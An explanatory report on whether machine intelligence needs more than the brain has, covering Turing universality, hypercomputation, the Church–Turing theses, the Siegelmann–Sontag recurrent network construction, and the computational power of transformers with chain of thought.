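# Does machine intelligence need more than the brain has? Universal computation, hypercomputation and the brain's scale

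## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions vary. The human brain is important in debates about whether such a machine is possible because it is a physical object that fits inside a skull and already has these abilities. If a brain works by computation, a large enough computer with the right program should be able to do what it does. Some critics reply that brains do something no computer can, and others that a brain does more computation than engineers will ever match.

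One argument for the possibility of AGI goes like this:

1. A recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another so that it carries a state from step to step, can compute whatever a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.)
2. The brain computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot.
3. The brain is finite and has human-level intelligence, so its resources are enough for human-level intelligence.

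Therefore a machine of at most the brain's complexity could have human-level intelligence, given the right program.

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the claim about recurrent networks for idealised versions of them. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known opponent of the claim that the brain computes nothing more than a Turing machine can.

The British mathematician Alan Turing made most of this argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast in May 1951. A digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results, because one can program it to calculate what that machine would print. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged assuming that calculation could in principle predict a brain's behaviour, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had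 denied on quantum grounds, and that the computer had enough storage and speed. He guessed that imitating a brain would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the few then running. His version does not use neural networks, and the argument works with any universal machine. The theorem about recurrent networks adds that hardware loosely like a brain's is powerful enough.

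### What an existing brain proves

A sufficiency bound is an amount of machinery known to be enough for a task, which may be more than the task needs. For example, a working program of 10,000 lines shows that 10,000 lines are enough, but not whether 500 would be. The brain gives a sufficiency bound for human-level intelligence. There are reasons to suspect that the minimum is lower, since a brain also has to manage breathing, balance and digestion, and evolution could build it only out of living cells.

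The bound "at most the brain's complexity" holds without qualification only for machines whose parts are as capable as neurons. A digital computer that imitates neurons may need many operations to do what a single connection between two neurons does in one. For other hardware, the brain's work has to be converted into an equivalent number of machine operations, which is the purpose of estimates in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second).

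Sceptics sometimes object that the brain's complexity does not match the complexity AI needs, which can mean two opposite things. The first is that AI needs more than a brain contains. Existing brains are direct evidence against this, so a sceptic who holds this view has to explain why machines would make worse use of the same resources. The second is that the brain is too complex for AI to match. The sufficiency bound does not answer this objection, because a bound can be finite and still too high to reach. Dettmers (2015) argued along these lines. He estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. Readers who confuse the two objections may take a large estimate of the brain's power as proof that intelligence needs something beyond the brain, which such an estimate does not show.

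This report is about ability. Whether a machine with human-level ability would also be conscious is a separate question, which matters here only when an author bases a claim about ability on consciousness, as Penrose does.

### Turing machines, universal computers and finite automata

The idealised computer in the argument comes from a description of a clerk doing sums. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person computing a number to a machine that can be in only finitely many conditions, and he justified the restriction by the limits of human memory. The machine has a control unit with finitely many states and an endless tape of squares, which corresponds to the clerk's paper. The control unit reads one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules specifies whether the machine writes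 or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

Turing's simplest example prints 010101… for ever, with four states. The machine prints 0 and steps right, steps right again, prints 1 and steps right, steps right again, and then returns to the state it started in. (The empty squares in between are for rough notes, which this machine does not need.)

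Turing then wrote the table of rules itself as a string of symbols. For the four-state machine, replacing the letters with digits turns the string into a 47-digit whole number. A single machine can read such a string from its tape, look up what the described machine would do at each step, and print the same output. This machine is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program a Turing machine can run, given enough time and memory. It doesn't have to be rebuilt for a new task, because the task is supplied as data. That is why Turing could tell his radio audience that a more complicated brain would require a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer.

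Without its tape, a Turing machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed, finite number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It cannot check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long strings, because it would run out of states for counting the open brackets. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise.

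Strictly speaking, every physical computer is a finite automaton, because a memory of *n* bits has only 2^*n* possible contents. Engineers still treat computers as universal because they can add memory when a task needs more. Similarly, if a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, it is also a finite automaton, and a person can add memory by writing on paper, which plays the role of a Turing machine's tape. A Turing machine can follow any finite table of rules, so on this description the brain computes nothing that a Turing machine can't. Someone who thinks the brain does more has to reject the description, for instance by holding that the brain's states form a continuum that no finite table captures.

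### The halting problem and hypercomputers

For some well-defined questions, no Turing machine can give the answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Running the program does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop the next day.

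No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. Christopher Strachey heard a proof of this from Turing and forgot the details, but Strachey (1965) published a version that takes a few lines. Suppose a program T could always determine correctly whether any other program stops. Now write a program P that runs T on P's own text. If T reports that P stops, P goes into an endless loop. If T reports that P never stops, P stops at once. T is wrong about P either way, so T cannot exist. P can run T on its own text because programs are strings of symbols, and one program can pass another's text, or its own, to a third as input.

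Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the paper contains neither the problem nor the familiar proof. Turing's machines were meant to run for ever, and he proved that no machine can decide the related question of whether a given machine will keep printing digits without end. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, because the result follows from ideas in his paper.

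The proof has a narrower scope than people often suppose. It rules out a Turing machine that decides halting for all Turing machines, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out in its 2023 revision, it does not rule out a device of some other kind that does so. A hypothetical device that computes something no Turing machine can is a hypercomputer. One imaginary example is a Turing machine that speeds up. It takes one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on, so that infinitely many steps fit into two seconds:

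$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2.$$

To decide whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on an answer square and simulates the program. If the program halts, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds the square holds the right answer.

No known machine is a hypercomputer. In *Hypercomputation*, Teuscher and Sipper (2002) noted that nobody had built one, and that most designs require either infinite precision or infinitely many steps in a finite time. They also noted that neither Turing nor Church had shown hypercomputers to be impossible.

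### Two Church–Turing theses

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by following fixed rules. Here, "following fixed rules" means using a method that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil.

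The main evidence is that several very different definitions of such methods pick out the same functions. Turing added an analysis of the clerk, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. He did not regard this as a proof. The logician Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but objected to the limit on states of mind, arguing that a mind keeps developing and that the number of its distinguishable states may grow without limit.

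The Church-Turing thesis concerns rote work. It leaves open what the brain does when a person is not following rules, and writers often miss this. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presents the thesis as a limit on all human thought. Elwes, in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, takes it to cover anything computable "by any means whatsoever", and points out that neural networks, cellular automata and even quantum computers compute nothing that an ordinary computer could not, given time. This is evidence for the wider claim, but people devised all of these systems in order to compute, which is not true of the brain.

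The argument about the brain needs something closer to the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that no physical system computes anything a Turing machine cannot. This is a claim about nature, so physics could refute it. It comes in several strengths, and Copeland and Shagrir hold in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that at the present stage of physics nobody knows whether any of them is true. The modest form, which Copeland and Shagrir separate from the bolder ones in *Physical Computability Theses*, covers only physical systems that compute. Piccinini (2011) defends a modest version in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*. A bolder form holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired degree of accuracy. It specifies a degree of accuracy because physical quantities may vary continuously, and a machine that works with separate symbols can then only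 approximate them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some possible counterexamples. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the three-dimensional wave equation can lead from a computable starting condition to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate. No one knows whether such a starting condition can occur in nature. Other proposals use gravity's slowing of time to give a computer infinite time to work while its user waits a finite time.

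The argument about the brain needs the physical thesis to hold only for brains, so it does not depend on whether these proposals succeed. A computer that used a black hole to solve the halting problem would refute the general thesis but not the claim about brains. A less exotic objection is that the mind involves chance. Elwes thinks this is the most likely of three ways to deny that the mind is computable, the others being that it has a non-physical ingredient and that the brain is a hypercomputer. But a machine can easily be given randomness too, for example from a supply of radium, as Turing suggested.

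### Computable, feasible, learnable

Even if a Turing machine can compute everything a brain can, it may take far too long. For example, a machine can test whether a logical formula is always true by checking every combination of true and false for its variables. The procedure is mechanical, so the problem is computable. But *n* variables give 2^*n* combinations, and for 100 variables a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for many formulas, but nobody has found one that is fast for all of them.

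The extended Church–Turing thesis is a separate claim about how long computations take. In Andrew Yao's version, if some device computes a function in time *T*, a Turing machine can compute it in time *T*^*k*, where *k* is a fixed number that depends on the problem. Whether quantum computers are a counterexample is still debated. Even where the thesis holds, the Turing machine can need far more steps. With *k* = 2, a job of 10^15 steps becomes one of 10^30. Brains prove that human-level intelligence is feasible for neurons, but whether it is feasible for silicon depends on how many operations a computer needs to imitate a brain.

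A network may be able to run a program without being able to learn it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and training adjusts these little by little in response to examples. A proof that some choice of weights would make the network run a given program does not guarantee that training will find those weights. The words "given the right program" leave this difficulty out of the argument. Turing recognised it, and compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars but has neither enough paper nor any idea what to put on it. He thought the best reason for refusing to call computers brains was that nobody knew how to program them to behave like brains. He believed that somebody would find such a program, and he expected the work to have much in common with teaching.

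## A recurrent network that can run any program

In *Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019) argues that AGI has to run on something more like a recurrent network than a feedforward one. In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output through a fixed number of layers. Schmidhuber considers such networks fundamentally insufficient and compares them to pocket calculators. He compares recurrent networks to general-purpose computers because they can in principle run any program that a laptop can.

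*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) describes a recurrent network's weights as its program. Changing the weights changes what the network computes, even if the units stay the same. This matters for AGI because a general problem solver must be able to run arbitrary problem-solving programs, so its controller must be a general-purpose computer (Schmidhuber, 2018, *One Big Net For Everything*). The theorem behind these claims dates from the early 1990s, and its proof shows how to build the network.

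### Networks of on-off units

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks whose units are either on or off. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Such units can act as logic gates. With inputs *a* and *b* and a threshold of 1.5, a unit computes "*a* and *b*", and with a threshold of 0.5 it computes "*a* or *b*". A unit can also store one bit by feeding its output back to itself. Once another unit has switched it on, it stays on until a negative input switches it off.

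A network of *N* such units has at most 2^*N* patterns of on and off, so it is a finite automaton. Kleene and Marvin Minsky proved that these networks and finite automata are equivalent, as *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts. The networks can therefore recognise all regular languages and no others, so they cannot check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long strings. A Turing machine can do this with a fixed control unit because its memory is on the tape.

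To do the same, a network with a fixed number of units would have to keep the whole tape in the values of its units, and on-off units cannot hold it. Hava Siegelmann, then a doctoral student at Rutgers University, and her supervisor Eduardo Sontag solved the problem with units that take values between 0 and 1.

### Storing a tape as two fractions

In the network that Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, constructed, all units update at the same moment. In simplified form, the rule is

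$$x(t+1) = \sigma\big(A\,x(t) + b\,u(t) + c\big).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the list of the units' values at time $t$, and $u(t)$ is the input. The matrix $A$ contains the weights between units, $b$ contains the weights from the input, and $c$ adds a constant to each unit. The function $\sigma$ changes negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, and leaves other results unchanged. All the weights and values are rational numbers, meaning ratios of whole numbers.

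The construction starts by splitting the Turing machine's tape into two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols that changes only at the top, where one can add a symbol ("push") or remove one ("pop"). One stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's current square, with the nearest on top. The other holds the current symbol and everything to its right, with the current symbol on top. To move right, the machine pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes it onto the left. To write, it pops the old symbol from the right stack and pushes a new one in its place. Two stacks and a control unit can therefore do whatever a Turing machine can.

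The network stores each stack as a single fraction *q*, written in base 4. Symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes right after the point. An empty stack is 0. The operations on a stack are then simple arithmetic, where *I* is the symbol to push or pop:

- push *I*: replace *q* with *q*/4 + *I*/2 + 1/4
- read the top: σ(4*q* − 2)
- pop *I*: replace *q* with 4*q* − 2*I* − 1
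- test whether the stack contains anything: σ(4*q*)

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for the new symbol. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits back. The following steps push a 0 and a 1 onto an empty stack and then remove them.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 0 | 0/4 + 0/2 + 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Push 1 | (1/4)/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 | 13/16 | 1, 0 |
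| Read the top | σ(13/4 − 2) = σ(5/4) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pop 1 | 13/4 − 2 − 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Test for content | σ(4 × 1/4) | 1 | 0 |
| Pop 0 | 4 × 1/4 − 0 − 1 | 0 | empty |
| Test for content | σ(0) | 0 | empty |

A full step of a Turing machine uses both stacks. Suppose the tape reads 1, 0, 1, the machine is on the middle square, and its rule is to replace a 0 with a 1 and move right. The left stack is 3/4 and the right stack is 7/16. Reading the right stack gives σ(7/4 − 2) = σ(−1/4) = 0, so the rule applies. Popping the 0 changes the right stack to 7/4 − 1 = 3/4. Pushing a 1 changes the left stack to 3/16 + 3/4 = 15/16. The machine now has two 1s to its left and is reading the last 1.

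In the base-4 code, any stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and any stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap never shrinks, however many symbols are underneath, so multiplying by 4 is always enough to tell the two apart. With ordinary binary fractions, σ could not read the top symbol reliably. A stack with 1 on top and 0s below it would be 0.5, while a stack with 0 on top and nineteen 1s below it would be about 0.499999. To output 1 for the first and 0 for the second, a unit would have to multiply the difference by about a million. Each additional symbol doubles the multiplier, so no fixed weight is large enough for every stack. In binary, a stack of 0s would also have the same value as an empty stack.

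### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The network also has to choose which operation to carry out. The obvious way is to multiply each possible result by a control signal that is 1 for the chosen operation and 0 for the others. Jordan Pollack had already described a universal network, which he called a "neuring machine", whose units multiplied their inputs. He conjectured that every universal network needed such multiplication. According to Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the conjecture was widely accepted for a time and led researchers to build networks that multiply.

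Siegelmann and Sontag refuted it by using σ as a gate. If the control signal *c* is 1, then σ(*q* + *c* − 1) is *q*. If *c* is 0, it is σ(*q* − 1), which is 0 because *q* is never above 1. This gives the same result as multiplying *q* by *c*, but uses only addition and clipping. For each stack, the network computes the four values the stack could have next: unchanged, with a 0 pushed, with a 1 pushed, or with the top popped. It then uses the gate to set three of them to 0 and adds all four.

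The control unit works similarly. Each state except the starting state has a unit that is on when the machine is in that state. In the starting state, all of these units are off. Other units detect combinations such as state 12 with a 1 on top of the left stack and nothing on the right stack. They switch on the unit for the next state and set the control signals for the stacks.

A network built this way for a universal Turing machine can run any program without any change to its weights, because the program is part of the input. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, by Siegelmann and Sontag, first gave its size as under 100,000 units. The 1992 conference paper reduced this to 1,058, with four network updates for each step of the machine. The journal version, *On the computational power of neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995), used only 886 units and simulated the machine in real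 time.

Siegelmann's thesis shows where the 886 units come from. Her universal machine has 84 states. Each stack can be empty, have 0 on top or have 1 on top, so two stacks have nine combinations, and the network needs 9 × 84 = 756 detectors. It needs another 84 units for the states, 24 for the contents and readings of the stacks, 6 for other jobs and 16 for input and output. Siegelmann called the total very conservative.

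The simulation also works in the other direction. Since every value in the network is a ratio of whole numbers, a Turing machine can calculate each update exactly. These networks therefore have the same power as Turing machines and the same limits. No program can determine, for every such network, whether a given unit will ever reach the value 0, because that would solve the halting problem. For a network of on-off units the question is solvable, since the network must eventually repeat a pattern. (Weights with infinitely many digits would in theory give more power than a Turing machine has, if no noise disturbed them.)

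### Does general intelligence need recurrence?

The theorem shows that a recurrent network can run any program. Schmidhuber also claims that a feedforward network isn't powerful enough for AGI, but Siegelmann and Sontag's paper contains a reason to qualify this. One can unfold a recurrent network of *N* units that runs for *T* steps into a feedforward network of about *N* × *T* units that computes the same thing, with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. This is wasteful, since unfolding a million steps of the 1,058-unit network would take about a billion units.

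A feedforward network can match a recurrent one on any task with a known limit on the number of steps, but it cannot keep running when a problem turns out to need more. Humans also think for a limited number of steps, so this difference doesn't show that human-level intelligence requires recurrence. Schmidhuber's argument is stronger as a claim about network size, because a network that reuses its units needs far fewer of them.

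The comparison with pocket calculators suggests another way round the limit. A person with a calculator can carry out a very long computation by writing down each result and keying it back in, so that the loop runs through the person and the paper. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can loop in a similar way by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

### The tape needs more and more digits

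A Turing machine's tape has no end, and Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores all of it in the digits of two numbers. The weights can be simple fractions. According to Siegelmann's thesis, one version of the construction needs only denominators up to 4 and numerators from −4 to 8. But the units' values need more digits as the tape's contents grow. Each symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two binary digits, so storing a megabyte of tape (about 8 million symbols) on one stack would take about 16 million binary digits. Two stacks that differ only in their hundredth symbol have values that differ by about 10^−60.

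A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 symbols. With such numbers, the universal network would have about 52 squares of tape. That is too few even for Turing's description of the machine that prints 010101…, which has 47 decimal digits, or about 156 binary digits. Many neural networks use 32-bit numbers or smaller ones. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) estimates that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 symbols, but counting only its 24 significant binary digits gives 12.

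Any fixed limit on precision turns the network back into a finite automaton. In the extreme case, a hard threshold replaces σ and every unit is 0 or 1, as Siegelmann (1996) notes. Restricting the weights to whole numbers has the same effect. If the units start at 0, each weighted sum is a whole number, and σ turns it into 0 or 1.

Unlimited time is the other unrealistic assumption. Siegelmann and Sontag's network reads its whole input and then computes for as long as it needs, whereas recurrent networks trained in practice usually take one step per symbol and must produce their answer when the input ends. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks of on-off units with finite precision and a fixed number of operations per symbol recognise only regular languages. Recurrent networks become as powerful as Turing machines if they have both arbitrary precision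 and unlimited time between symbols.

A laptop is strictly a finite automaton too, but its owner can add another disk without changing the processor. Giving the 886-unit network more memory would mean making the same two numbers more precise, which becomes physically impossible long before the tape reaches a useful length.

Two later designs avoid this problem by using more units instead of more digits. *Implementation of universal computation via small recurrent finite precision neural networks* (Hobbs and Siegelmann, 2015) describes a network of 52 fixed-precision neurons that is equivalent to a universal Turing machine with a limited tape. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) removes the limit on the tape. Its network has 54 neurons and a memory module that adds neurons when the tape grows and removes them when they are no longer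 needed. This network is universal in the same practical sense as a laptop, and its running time is proportional to that of the Turing machine it simulates, however large the memory becomes.

The argument about the brain doesn't need an unlimited tape. If a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, a large enough network of on-off units can do what it does, and the results of McCulloch, Pitts and Kleene are enough to show this. The conversion from automaton to network in Siegelmann's thesis uses about three units per state, which would be impractical for a brain, since a memory of only 300 bits has about 10^90 possible states. But if a network stores its memory bit by bit, in units that feed back to themselves, the number of memory units it needs is proportional to the number of bits. The size needed for a brain depends on how much the brain stores and computes, which can't be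 derived from the theorem.

These constructions also differ from a brain in that all their units update at the same time. *Turing universal neural networks do not require global clocks* (Siegelmann, Siegelmann and Chung, 2026) reports that universality doesn't depend on synchronized updates.

### Finding the weights by training

Siegelmann and Sontag worked out their weights by hand. They wrote in their first paper that they were ignoring training and whether such a network would be practical to build, so whether training could find such weights is a separate question.

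Engineers usually train a network by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight slightly. Weiss and colleagues think this method is unlikely to find carefully arranged solutions like Siegelmann and Sontag's, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about any construction that relies on arbitrary precision. The base-4 code works only if the weights are exactly right. If a weight that should be 4 is 4.01, every pop slightly distorts the symbols underneath.

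Recurrent networks also have a training problem of their own, which Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. To find how an early step affected a late error, backpropagation carries the error signal back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, a hundred steps reduce the signal to about 0.00003 of its size. With a factor of 1.1, they enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Either way, the network fails to learn connections between distant events, which are common in a program that runs for thousands of steps.

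An alternative is to search for weights by trial and error, with methods modelled on evolution. In 2015 Schmidhuber reported that this works for networks with a few hundred or a few thousand weights, but that networks big enough to process video have too many possible programs to search directly. In one case his group searched instead for a short code that described the weights, and so evolved a network of over a million weights that drove a simulated car using only a video image.

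Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a recurrent network designed to overcome the problem of shrinking and growing error signals. It was the standard choice for speech recognition and translation before transformers replaced it. Each of its memory cells updates by the rule

$$\text{new value} = f \times \text{old value} + i \times \text{candidate},$$

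where *f* and *i* are gates between 0 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell keeps its old value and adds the candidate. If the candidate is +1 for one symbol and −1 for another, the cell is a counter. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative, takes a weighted average of the old value and the candidate instead. Its values always stay between −1 and 1, so it can count higher only by making ever finer distinctions.

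Weiss and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can count without limit at finite precision and that GRUs can't. They grouped ReLU networks, recurrent networks whose units clip negative values to 0 but have no upper limit, with the LSTMs. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about precision. A counter that grows forever needs more and more digits, so with a fixed number of digits it eventually runs out. It runs out much later than a stack does, though. A 32-bit number can count in ones to 16,777,216 but can hold only a dozen or so symbols of a tape.

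To test whether networks learn to count, Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognise strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. This is the simplest form of bracket matching, with all the opening brackets first. The training strings had up to 100 *a*'s. The LSTM answered correctly up to 256 *a*'s, but by 39 *a*'s the GRU was already accepting strings with one *b* too many. On a random test set of 1,000 strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. When the strings also had to end in an equal number of *c*'s, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

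This is good evidence that training can find a small algorithm rather than just memorise examples. Counting is also closer to universal computation than it sounds, since a machine with two exact counters and unlimited time can compute anything a Turing machine can. But a machine limited to one step per symbol can't recognise palindromes, however many counters it has, while a machine with two stacks could do so easily if it had time to go back over the input.

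The counter that the LSTM learned was also slightly wrong. Its gates had not quite reached 1, so it might, for example, add 0.99 for each *a* and subtract 0.98 for each *b*. Above 256 the errors added up, and the network began to reject correct strings and accept strings with an extra *b*. Weiss and colleagues had stopped training once the network got every string in a separate validation set right, so training did not correct errors too small to matter in strings of that length.

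## Transformers that write out their steps

Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem doesn't directly cover today's leading language models, because most of them are transformers, which have no recurrent connections. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with a weighted average of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A small feedforward network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

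Engineers fix the number of layers in a transformer when they design it. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers. A transformer that answers immediately therefore does a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reports that without intermediate steps, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits of logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate may take a majority vote among any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the proof builds a small circuit for each part of each transformer layer, then joins the circuits together.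 The majority gates compute attention's averages.

The result assumes logarithmic precision, so the number of digits in the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of digits is fixed, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. No such transformer can tell whether most of the symbols are 1s in strings of every length.

### Following five cups

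Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, someone reads out a list of swaps, and the task is to name the final order. Swapping positions 1 and 2 changes ABCDE to BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 4 then gives BDCAE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives EDCAB. There are only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can do the task, and so can a recurrent network that updates its state once per swap.

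A transformer that answers at once needs a shortcut, such as combining the swaps in pairs. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, and two rearrangements in a row amount to another. Combining in this way reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a million swaps in 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if the list is long enough.

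Most complexity theorists believe that no shortcut works in a fixed number of layers for lists of every length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup task is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate has at most two inputs. A fixed-depth solution would therefore make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Nobody has ruled that out. (Circuits of fixed depth can handle four cups.)

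The limit matters less for lists of realistic length. A model with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle follow a million swaps without writing anything down. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can recognise every regular language if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length (cited in Li and Wang, 2025, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*). A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, could get the extra depth without extra weights.

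A transformer that writes down the order after each swap doesn't need a shortcut. To write the next order, it finds the last order it wrote and the next swap, then exchanges two letters, which takes the same amount of work every time. For 1,000 swaps it writes 1,000 orders, or 5,000 letters. The written text, called a chain of thought, keeps track of the current order, as the recurrent network's state does.

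Writing out the steps also removes small numerical errors. The LSTM that learned to count failed on long strings because tiny inaccuracies in its state added up. A transformer chooses one letter at each step, so an inaccuracy disappears unless it is large enough to change the choice. A wrong letter stays in the text, though. If each step is 99.99% reliable and nothing checks the results, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is about 37%.

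### Reconstructing a tape from a list of moves

A transformer can imitate any Turing machine in a similar way. For each step of the machine, it writes one token recording the symbol the machine wrote, its new state and the direction it moved, so it doesn't need to copy out the whole tape each time. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position. It then looks for the most recent step at that position and reads off what the machine wrote there. For example, if the machine starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left, it is on square 1. It was last there at its second step, so it now reads the symbol it wrote then.

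Attention makes this slightly awkward because it computes averages rather than sums. A machine on square *x* after *i* steps has an average move of *x*/*i*, so square 1 shows up as 1/3 after three steps and 1/5 after five. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and rescales the list to length 1. They apply it to (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*). The rescaling cancels *i*, and the result, $\phi_x$, depends only on the square. For two squares *q* and *k*,

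$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. Attention can therefore pick out the steps at the right square by looking for the largest product.

This also shows why the proof needs growing precision. For squares 1,000 and 1,001, the product falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10^−13, which is too small a difference to register in a 32-bit number. But the required precision grows slowly, and telling neighbouring squares apart at square 1,000,000 takes only about 80 binary digits. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network would need about two million to store a million symbols on one stack. The transformer needs far fewer because it stores its tape in the text and uses its numbers only to find the right place there.

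### How much each number of steps adds

The power of a transformer with logarithmic precision depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length *n*. In the table, P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
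| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every regular language, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal earlier proved a looser limit for logarithmically many steps, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter one in the table. For an input of 1,000 tokens, ten written steps add very little to what a transformer can compute, but one step per token is enough to solve the cups problem.

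The result in the row for unlimited steps goes back to Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, who proved in 2021 that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), that proof assumed arbitrary precision and hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal reduced the precision to logarithmic, but they kept a form of hard attention and slightly changed the normalisation. Their transformer must also be able to look back over everything it has written, so its context (the text it can attend to at once) has to grow with the running time. Real models use softmax attention, which weights all tokens smoothly. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that works with softmax attention at logarithmic precision, so the result doesn't require hard attention.

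Le and colleagues proved that transformers can always solve more problems if they can write enough extra steps. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, some problems are solvable with *r*(*n*)^1.01 steps but not with *r*(*n*), and the same holds for any exponent above 1. This follows from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so unlike the claim about the cups, it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

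### A transformer of fixed size

Li and Wang proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its context grows. Longer problems therefore don't require more precise numbers, which would, strictly speaking, make the model bigger. Their construction treats the context as a queue. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the transformer adds a new one at the end, so the contents of the machine's tape keep circulating through the context.

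The context then has to be only about as long as the tape the machine uses, however long the machine runs. The price is more writing. For a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 squares of tape, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes about a million tokens and must be able to look back over all of them. Li and Wang's needs a context of about 1,000 tokens but may write around a billion. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

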